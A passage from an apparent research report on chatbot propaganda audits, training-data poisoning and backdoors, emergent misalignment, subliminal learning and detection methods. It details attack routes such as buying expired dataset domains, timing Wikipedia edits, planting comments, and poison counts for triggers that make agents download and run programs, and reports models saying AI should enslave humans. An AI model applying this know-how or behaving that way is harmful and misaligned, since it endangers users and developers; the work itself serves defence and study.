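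NewsGuard's figures don't show where the false answers came from either. Chatbots repeated a false claim in 151 responses, but only 56 responses linked to the Pravda network, including any that didn't repeat a claim. Since Pravda copies everything it publishes, a chatbot could have found the same claim in the original Russian source. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia pages cite the network, so a chatbot could also have found the claim through Wikipedia.

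### Audits in 2026

In July 2026, Euronews reported on a study by the British think tank Demos of a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it, and the EU and the US have sanctioned it. According to Nilsson-Julien's article, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and asked five models about them in English, German and French. One claim was that Ukraine puts dead soldiers' bodies in meat products.

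The study *GEO for Geopolitics* covers 3,000 responses, according to its co-author Miller in *AI Manipulation*. In 16.6 per cent, the model endorsed the foundation's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated its reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. In another 30.9 per cent, it discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions, and in 52 per cent it rejected or debunked the claims in some way. The 16.6 per cent figure is not directly comparable with those from either 2025 audit, because it includes responses that presented a false claim as one side of a debate.

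The models included GPT-4.1 Mini, Mistral Small 3.2, Grok 4.20, Gemini 2.5 Flash and one from Anthropic. OpenAI told Euronews that it had since retired its model, which had been available only through the API and not in ChatGPT. Mistral also distinguished the raw model from its finished product. So the study shows that these models can repeat such claims, but not how often users of current chat products see them.

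Nilsson-Julien also quotes a member of the Demos team, who said that hundreds of small technical details make the foundation's pages more visible to AI systems. A critic, in flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, accepts that models play along with roughly one in six leading questions about invented stories, but denies that this proves deliberate rigging. The critic is right that the response rates are not evidence of intent. A more direct test of the Demos team's claim would be to change those details on a private copy of the pages and check whether a search tool still selects them.

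Citation counts alone can give an even broader picture, but an answer that cites state or state-aligned media may still be accurate. At a March 2026 event recorded in *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), published by the US think tank FDD, a researcher on the ISD audit said that about one in five queries had returned citations of Russian state media. A separate FDD study (2026) counted citations of state-aligned media, including Qatar's Al Jazeera.

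The newest audit, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), is more reassuring. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. On average, chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot that received this question corrected the premise, so a leading question does not always produce a false answer.

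NewsGuard's debunking rate in 2025 was 48 per cent, but the claims and questions were different, so the two figures do not prove that chatbots have improved. Unlike the earlier audits, NPR's also compared chatbots with ordinary search. This comparison is more informative because a false answer matters less if the user would have found the same claim through a search engine. Chatbots left users with an unchallenged falsehood less often than search engines did, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

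### Designing a sound audit

An audit should start from a public list of false claims, such as a fact-checker's database, and draw from it at random. NewsGuard traced 207 false claims to the network but does not explain how it chose the 15 it tested. An auditor who picks the strangest or most obscure claims can unintentionally raise or lower the result.

An audit needs a similar true claim for each false one. Alyukov and colleagues treated "no" as the right answer to all 13 questions, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored perfectly. The test of GPT-4 that used only prime numbers had the same weakness. To match the claim about Truth Social, an auditor could ask whether Ukraine has blocked the Russian social network VKontakte, which it did in 2017. A chatbot that denies both bans is not good at recognising propaganda.

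The auditor then writes a neutral, a leading and a malicious version of each question and reports the results for each version separately. With 40 false claims, 40 true ones, three versions and five runs of each, the audit needs 1,200 responses per chatbot. The report should give the model version, date, country, language and search setting.

As in other tests, more claims usually help more than extra runs. If n is the total number of responses, m the number per claim and ρ the correlation between responses about the same claim, the effective sample size is approximately

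n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, n is 416 and m is 32. If the correlation ρ were 0.3, the audit would contain as much information as 40 independent responses, and the 95 per cent interval for the share of false answers would be about 1 to 17 per cent instead of 3 to 8 per cent. With the same correlation, NewsGuard's interval would be about 22 to 48 per cent. The two intervals still don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two audits.

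Two people should code every response independently, without knowing which chatbot wrote it. Neither of the 2025 audits reports how often its coders agreed. Raw agreement can be misleading when false answers are rare, so auditors often use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose each coder marks 5 per cent of responses as false and they agree on 95 per cent of all responses. Random marking at the same rate would give 90.5 per cent agreement, so kappa is only 0.47. The auditor should then clarify the rules and have the coders start again.

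The coders need separate categories for repeating the claim as fact, repeating it with a caveat, debunking it and giving no answer. They should separately record each link to a propaganda site and whether the response uses it as support or as an example of disinformation. A single "propaganda rate" would have hidden the difference between Gemini, which repeated claims without linking to Pravda, and Copilot, which mostly linked to Pravda without repeating the claims.

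### Telling grooming from a data void

To separate the two explanations, an auditor has to independently vary the number of reliable pages about a claim and the number of propaganda copies. The table gives invented rates at which a chatbot might repeat false claims under three possible explanations.

| Explanation | Few reliable pages, few copies | Few reliable pages, many copies | Many reliable pages, few copies | Many reliable pages, many copies |
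|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the void matters | 20% | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| Copies matter, but only in a void | 20% | 35% | 3% | 3% |
| Copies matter everywhere | 20% | 35% | 3% | 12% |

Answers about well-known claims contained no Pravda links, which is evidence against the third explanation, at least for retrieval. This result can't distinguish between the first two, because Alyukov and colleagues did not compare obscure claims that the network had copied many times with equally obscure ones that it had copied rarely.

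An auditor could make this comparison on the live web by counting the pages on each side. But the Pravda network may make more copies of stories that are already popular elsewhere, and that popularity could also affect the answers. A private document collection avoids this problem because the auditor controls how many pages each side has. The auditor can also remove all the Pravda pages and ask again. If the false answers persist, they must come from other documents, the model's training or the wording of the question.

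To test for grooming through training data, an auditor must turn search off. Even then, a model might repeat a claim only because the question assumes it is true, so the auditor should also ask about similar false claims that nobody has published. If the model repeats these as often as it repeats the Pravda network's claims, the audit shows a tendency to agree with the user and provides no evidence that the network influenced the model's training.

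## How poisoned training data changes a model

Common Crawl, the archive in which DFRLab found Pravda pages, supplies much of the text for pretraining. If a developer trains a model on planted text, the text can install a backdoor, so that the model correctly gives Australia's capital as "Canberra" unless the question contains the trigger. Planted text can also make the model give ordinary users the wrong answer, "Sydney". Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, can change how the model behaves on unrelated subjects.

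### How planted text gets into training data

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues described two cheap ways to poison training data in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023). The first exploits datasets that are only lists of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the content separately. When a website on the list expires, an attacker can buy its address and put new content there. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of either of two large image collections. The second uses Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its articles at predictable times. An attacker who adds false text to an article just before Wikipedia copies it gets that text into the copy, even if a volunteer removes it from the article minutes later. Several later papers, including *The 'Sure' Trap*, call the first attack "split-view" and the second "frontrunning".

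Wikipedia is only a small part of a modern training set. It supplies 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, an open collection, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They studied a route that reaches many more websites, which is posting comments under other people's pages. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

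P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4 per cent. To avoid posting anything online, they replaced existing comments in saved copies with their own text. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9 per cent of these comments. Three sets of filters then removed pages that were badly formed, not in English or of low quality, and 5.5 per cent passed all three. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13 per cent, so an attacker who wanted 250 planted pages in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages.

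Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who posted only on pages with comments would need about 6,300 posts, assuming that every post stayed online and a crawler collected it. But many sites block automated posting, and other developers may filter more strictly than the makers of Dolma 3. Graf and colleagues also tested online advertisements and found that they do not work, because the saved pages contain only empty advertising slots.

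Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages before training on them. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims, so it protects less against ordinary-looking falsehoods than against obviously strange text.

### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest study of how much poisoned data a backdoor requires, including the gibberish backdoors that Anthropic and its partners built with 250 documents. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the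 datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination of model and dataset size, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained three models for each number of poisoned documents, or 72 models in total.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish picked at random from a vocabulary. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure its effect straight after pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests can only be measured once the model has learned to refuse them.

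They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which shows how improbable the tokens in a text are:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ_i ln p_i)

Here n is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability of token i given the text before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The researchers compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The table's values are approximate readings from charts published by Anthropic.

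| Poisoned documents | Did the backdoor work? | Increase in perplexity at the end | Share of training completed when the increase began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No, at any size | No clear increase | – |
| 250 | Yes, at every size | 240 for the smallest model, 400–520 for the others | 45–75% |
| 500 | Yes, at every size | 355–460 | 20–25% |

In the 7-billion and 13-billion models, the backdoor began to appear after training on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the full dataset contained 250 or 500 of them. The smallest model needed roughly 150 to 250. The researchers tested no datasets with between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, so 250 worked but is not an exact threshold.

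### A fixed number or a fixed percentage

In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Under that assumption, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares this fixed amount with 0.1 per cent of the training data.

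| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the larger amount of clean text. Another likely reason is that the trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so extra clean text does little to contradict the planted pattern. A false claim about Australia's capital is different, because many clean pages correctly name Canberra as the capital. When Krestnikov trained models on contradictory solutions to the same problems, the proportions in the data mattered. The fixed number therefore probably does not apply to false claims about well-covered subjects.

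In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it a different backdoor, which made it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1 to 5 per cent, but success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. Putting many of them in one training step made each less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the behaviour.

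The timing of the poison made little difference in this experiment. Pythia learned the backdoor after about four fully poisoned steps, whether they came a quarter of the way through training, halfway or near the end. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to poison changes as training progresses, but it measures how much gibberish or text in another language harms a model's predictions of clean text, not whether a trigger works.

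The 250-document study has three main limits. It tested a very simple behaviour, producing gibberish. Its largest model was far smaller than leading commercial ones, and the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could get a single page into the data could make that page longer. Getting poison into the data is therefore a bigger obstacle than writing 250 documents.

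Graf and colleagues use Souly's figure of 250 documents to estimate how many web pages an attacker would need, but their planted comments averaged only 37.5 words. An attacker would need more than 8,000 such comments, at about 50 tokens each, to supply as much text as Souly's 250 documents. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would install a backdoor.

### Backdoors planted during fine-tuning

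Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, and developers often get them from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker might infiltrate such a contractor, although researchers have studied this route less than poisoning through web pages.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the request ended with a three-word trigger. For every poisoned example, they included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. The researchers fitted a formula to the results:

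success rate = 0.86 × n^(−(0.86^β))

Here n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. According to the formula, a success rate of 80 per cent takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn against using the formula to predict results for much larger sets, because other formulas could fit the same data.

They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. The success rate passed 80 per cent with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. But the number depended strongly on the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. At the highest rate they tried, 20 poisoned examples were enough, and at the lowest it took 90. An attacker who doesn't know the training settings therefore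 can't know exactly how many poisoned examples are needed.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. After 100,000 clean examples, its success rate was close to zero. Clean pretraining also weakened Pythia's German backdoor, but only slowly. At first, phrases that merely resembled the trigger sometimes activated Pythia's backdoor. Further training largely stopped this but left much of the backdoor in place, so a tester would be less likely to discover it by accident.

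The researchers also simulated safety training by giving the models German questions with English answers. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30 per cent. With Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero. This test favours the defender because the examples oppose the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know that a backdoor makes the model write German has no reason to include such examples. Souly and colleagues did not put the models they had poisoned to produce gibberish through realistic post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a finished product.

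Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make a model download a program from the attacker's web address and run it. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 per cent was poisoned. They then turned the models into agents that type commands on a user's computer. This post-training used only clean data and included example answers, training on people's preferences and practice on command-line tasks.

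The researchers used two triggers. One was a string of ten rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in an ordinary request. The table shows how often the backdoor worked after all post-training. Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if at least one run produced the harmful command.

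| Model | Ordinary file path | Rare punctuation marks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The success rate per attempt may be much lower. If each run had the same chance of success, a chance of about 8 per cent would give 92.7 per cent over 32 runs. The 32-run measure still makes sense for an attacker who has many opportunities and needs only one success.

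The backdoor rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and writes commands. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore have missed it. Post-training made the backdoor work more often. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the success rate was 92.0 per cent after the first stage, 91.3 per cent after the second and 92.7 per cent after the third.

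The format of the planted documents also affected how often the attack succeeded. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant gave the harmful command, and others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.7 per cent with the prose documents and 3.2 per cent with the imitation conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean conversations overwrites a planted pattern of replies but does not correct a planted belief about what a path requires, though they did not test this explanation directly.

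The backdoor needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish attack. A 0.1 per cent share is about 500,000 documents in this dataset. With 2,500 documents and the punctuation trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the harmful command for only 1.4 per cent of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. With 50,000 documents the figure was 0.8 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference between them is probably noise, but 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in Souly's experiment, had little effect on this more complex behaviour.

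Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with model size in every setup. Their concern is reasonable, but their largest model had 4 billion parameters. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues had found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors survived safety training better in larger models, though they installed the backdoors through fine-tuning. None of these experiments shows how many documents an attacker would have to put on the public web to plant a lasting backdoor in a leading commercial model.

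### False medical claims

Planted text can also affect people who never use a trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025) by adding AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a widely used training dataset, and training models on the result. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the study's senior researcher works, an attacker could, for example, hide a fake article in a web page's code, where a crawler would read it but visitors would not see it.

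In one experiment, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 per cent, with false articles about vaccines. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this took 2,000 articles and increased harmful content by 4.8 per cent. TechSpot reports that more than 7 per cent of answers were wrong when the same share of the data was poisoned. The figures measure different things and may come from different models, so they do not necessarily conflict.

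The amount of planted text was similar to the 420,000 tokens used in the 250-document study. But the medical poison had a much weaker effect, since most answers remained harmless. This fits the idea that clean text on a subject competes with planted claims about it, although the experiments differ in too many ways to prove it.

The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. Those benchmarks cover medicine broadly, so a few errors on selected topics can leave the total score unchanged. According to TechSpot, neither different prompts nor later instruction tuning removed the problem.

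NYU Langone's summary says that the researchers injected misinformation into GPT-4 and Llama 2. This appears to be a mistake, because outsiders cannot change the data a finished commercial model was trained on. According to TechSpot, the researchers used Llama 2 only as an example when estimating what an attack on a larger model would cost.

Alber and colleagues also built software that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of verified relations between medical terms, such as which drug treats which disease. The software finds the medical terms in an answer, identifies the relations stated between them and flags any relation missing from the graph as possible misinformation.

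The screen caught 91.9 per cent of harmful content. The paper gives an F1 score of 85.7 per cent, which combines this rate with the share of flags that are correct. This implies that about 80 per cent of flags were correct. In ordinary use, where harmful answers should be much rarer, a larger share of flags would be false alarms. A graph may also lack new but true findings. The screen's advantage is that it works on any model's output, without access to the training data.

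Graf and colleagues found that some planted opinions fade after fine-tuning. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included texts favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They compared the probabilities the models assigned to two matching sentences, one favouring each company. With 0.1 per cent poisoned data, the largest pretrained model preferred the promoted company in 71.5 per cent of tests, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the figures were 54.0 and 51.3 per cent. With only 60 pairs of test sentences, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

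Smaller models kept more of the planted preference after fine-tuning. In the model with 65 million parameters, the shift fell from 18.6 percentage points to 7.4. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for backdoors. Clean fine-tuning may affect ordinary opinions more than it affects responses to a trigger that never appears in the clean data. But the two studies also used different models and training methods, and Graf and colleagues measured the probabilities of prepared sentences, not answers that a model wrote.

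### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on subjects the training data never mentions. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws, without warning the user. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

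The researchers used several controls to find out what caused the change. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so training on code in general was not the cause. Another model was trained on the same insecure code, but in its training examples the user asked for the code for a security class. That model almost never gave hostile answers. The insecure code alone therefore cannot explain the change, and the apparent intention behind it seems to matter. The models trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests, unlike models trained to comply with such requests.

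The 20 per cent figure overstates how often the problem would appear in general use, because the researchers chose questions that tended to produce it. On a broader set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent.

The effect can also stay hidden unless the prompt contains a trigger. When the training data contained insecure code only after a certain phrase, the model gave hostile answers to about half of the selected questions when the phrase was present and to fewer than 0.1 per cent when it was absent.

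Other researchers have since reproduced the effect with different data and models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. The models gave harmful answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Their answers were coherent 99 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for an open model trained on insecure code, so general damage to the models probably does not explain the effect. The decline Kaplan measured in Qwen after training it on mostly harmful medical advice is another example.

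The change may be fairly easy to reverse once a developer notices it. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour. They also found that an internal pattern associated with villainous characters became more active in the affected models. Strengthening this pattern in a normal model produced harmful answers, and weakening it in an affected model reduced them. This is good evidence that the original fine-tuning strengthened a general tendency the model had already learned in pretraining.

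In these experiments, bad examples made up all or most of the fine-tuning data on the subject. The experiments show what such data can do, but not whether a few planted examples in a large, varied dataset would have the same effect.

### Subliminal learning

Developers often train one model on text written by another. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that this can pass on traits that do not appear in the text. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every reply that contained anything except numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a student model, a second copy of the original, on 10,000 of the remaining replies.

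After this training, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction did not have this effect, so training on lists of numbers was not enough by itself to produce the preference.

Harmful traits spread in the same way. The researchers used a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and they also removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666. The student gave harmful answers to almost 10 per cent of open questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of normal teachers and none for the original model.

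The effect usually disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. For example, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher did not pick up the teacher's preference. The numbers' influence therefore seems to depend on a shared starting point, since any capable model might have picked up a hidden message about owls.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose teacher and student start with identical parameters, and the owl training changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. The teacher's outputs then change by approximately JΔ, where J is a matrix that describes how each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one small training step of size α to imitate those outputs, its parameters change by αJᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two changes is

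Δ · (αJᵀJΔ) = α‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student's parameters therefore cannot move against the teacher's change, and usually move partly in the same direction, even if the imitated outputs have nothing to do with owls. If the two models start from different parameters, J differs and the argument no longer holds. The calculation covers only one small step, so it explains how such transfer is possible but does not predict how strong it will be after thousands of steps.

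Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* and traced much of it to a few tokens where teacher models with different preferences would have produced different numbers. Excluding those tokens from training removed most of the transfer. The effect also appears fragile, since small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts usually prevented it. Subliminal learning is a risk when a developer trains a model on the output of a closely related one, but planted web text from an unrelated model is unlikely to cause it.

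## Checking training data and trained models for poisoning

A poisoned model can answer almost every question normally, so a developer who suspects poisoning has to examine the training text, the finished model or both. Usually only the developer or the makers of an open dataset have the text. Most checks of a finished model need its parameters, so customers who can only send questions to a commercial service can't run them.

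### Filtering the training text

A provenance record lists where and when the developer obtained each document. If a website turns out to be a propaganda outlet, the developer can use the record to remove everything that came from it. If the record also includes a checksum for each document, a short code computed from its contents, the developer can tell whether a page has changed since the record was made. This protects against attackers who buy expired websites and replace their pages, but not against a page that was already false when it was recorded. Lists of trusted and blocked sites also miss some poisoned text, because an attacker can post a comment on a respected site.

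Removing duplicates weakens propaganda that relies on many copies, but it can miss translations because they share few words with the original. Deduplication would not have removed the poisoned documents in the 250-document study, because each contained different random gibberish. A quality filter is more likely to catch gibberish, but it can easily miss a fluent false claim.

Anomaly detection looks for documents that differ from the rest. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, describe defences before training as methods that find and remove suspicious samples. Poisoned documents are so rare that even an accurate filter can flag mostly clean ones. Suppose a developer has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter that catches 99 per cent of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the clean ones.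 The filter flags about a million documents, of which about 248, or one in 4,000, are poisoned, so it cannot identify the attack. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag only about one clean document in four million.

The developer can still stop the attack without identifying it. Discarding everything the filter flags removes 0.1 per cent of the data and leaves two or three poisoned documents. In the 250-document study, 100 poisoned documents were too few to install the backdoor.

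The 99 per cent figure is the weak point of this calculation. One attacker's documents tend to resemble each other, so a filter that misses one may miss them all. An average of 99 per cent could mean that the filter catches nearly all the documents in every attack, or that it catches every document in 99 attacks out of 100 and none in the other. It makes sense to test a filter on several kinds of planted document and report a separate rate for each.

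### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

DFRLab checked how much state propaganda had reached Common Crawl. By November 2024, the archive contained 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site, and a year later about 40,000. One reason is that the site gives crawlers a sitemap, a directory that makes its pages easy to collect. The total is still tiny for an archive that releases about 2 billion items a month, and developers filter the archive before they train on it.

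DFRLab used a completion test to find out whether a model had trained on such text. The researchers gave the model the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it continued with the rest. They chose Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has had only pretraining, because post-training can hide memorised text.

The model reproduced a January 2023 article by RT almost word for word. The article repeated a false story about US-Ukrainian biological laboratories, and Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times in 2023. The match is strong evidence that the training data included the article, because a model that hadn't seen it would be very unlikely to guess such a long passage. Even if it could guess each next token correctly 90 per cent of the time, its chance of getting 200 in a row right would be less than one in a billion (0.9^200). But the match doesn't show that Meta got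 the text from Common Crawl, since other sites may have copied it.

The test failed for Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from its site "Reliable Russian News", but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of them. DFRLab concludes that a page in the archive does not always end up in a model's training data. That conclusion is right, but the failed test is weak evidence for it, because a model can train on a page without memorising it.

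The researchers could not properly test the Pravda articles, because most of them appeared after December 2023, when the Llama model's training data ends. The audit therefore shows that Pravda pages are in the archive, not that any model has trained on them. Even if a model completed an article successfully, that would not show that the text influences its ordinary answers. A model may continue an RT article when given its first sentence and still correctly reject the story when asked about it. To measure influence, researchers would have to compare the answers of a model trained on the article with those of one trained without it.

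A website's design can keep its text out of Common Crawl's archive. Glassbridge, a network of sites run by Chinese public relations firms, uses a script to load its articles, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run that script. The archived pages that DFRLab checked contained no article text.

### Whether only full retraining removes poison

The published experiments do not support DFRLab's general claim that once harmful content is in a model's parameters, the only remedy is to retrain the model from the beginning. Further training on clean data almost removed some of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues had planted, although Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor survived all post-training.

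Targeted latent adversarial training trains a model to behave well while researchers disturb its internal calculations. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), this method removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training, even when researchers didn't know the trigger.

Pruning, which deletes parts of the model, works less well. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested it on backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Deleting half of the attention heads, the components that relate tokens to each other, cut the backdoors' success rate from about 21 to 10 per cent, but also lowered the models' scores on a general-knowledge test by about a quarter. For backdoors that made replies strongly negative, deleting 90 per cent of the targeted components or parameters raised the success rate from 46 per cent to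 between 61 and 81 per cent.

Even when a treatment seems to work, a developer who does not know the trigger cannot check the result. A model may still recognise a trigger without acting on it, so *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) measures recognition and harmful behaviour separately. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which covers a multi-year US intelligence research programme, calls complete removal an unsolved problem. Full retraining will install the same backdoor again unless the developer first removes the poisoned documents.

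### What the checks of a finished model require

| Method | Access to the model | What else the tester needs | What the method returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a clean model | Parameters | A similar model believed to be clean; ordinary prompts | Subjects on which the two models differ most |
| Training-data attribution | Parameters | The training data and a suspicious answer | Training examples that may have caused the answer |
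| Trigger search | Parameters, or millions of queries | For some methods, the behaviour to look for | Words or phrases that set off a behaviour |
| Activation probe | Parameters | Examples of normal and harmful behaviour | A warning when the model seems about to misbehave |

### Comparing a model with a clean one

Two models can differ in many harmless ways, so a direct comparison of their parameters shows little. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, first train the harmless differences away. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it on ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes at each layer. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. For a new prompt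 x, the remaining difference is

D(x) = Σ_l ‖r_l(x) − s_l(x)‖

Here r_l and s_l are the activations of the retrained clean model and the suspect model at layer l. A large value means the suspect model processes this prompt in a way the clean model did not learn. A variant that compares only the directions of the activations usually separated the prompts better, and the figures below use that variant.

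In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. The group of prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and the group about an obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.7 above it. Neither group contained the trigger, but together they would give a tester a good idea of it.

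On all eight backdoored models, prompts related to the trigger ranked higher than expected by chance. The method did much worse at finding possible political censorship in the Chinese model DeepSeek-7B, where no relevant group of prompts reached the top ten. It is also unlikely to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters, because no ordinary subject resembles it. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts closely related to the triggers.

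The ranking alone cannot show whether a model has a backdoor, so somebody has to read and investigate the top groups. Haselhorst and colleagues treat a score 1.645 standard deviations above average as unusual, but about 26 of 518 groups would pass this threshold by chance if the scores followed a normal distribution. Hughes and colleagues also object that a tester often has no model known to be clean.

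### Tracing an answer to training examples

Training-data attribution estimates how a model's output would change if a developer removed a training example or gave it more weight. The classic method uses influence functions. If the weight of a training example z rises slightly, the change in the model's loss on an output x is proportional to

I(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L measures how the loss on an example changes with each parameter, and the Hessian H measures how the gradient of the total training loss changes with the parameters. A large negative value means that giving z more weight in training would have made the output x more likely.

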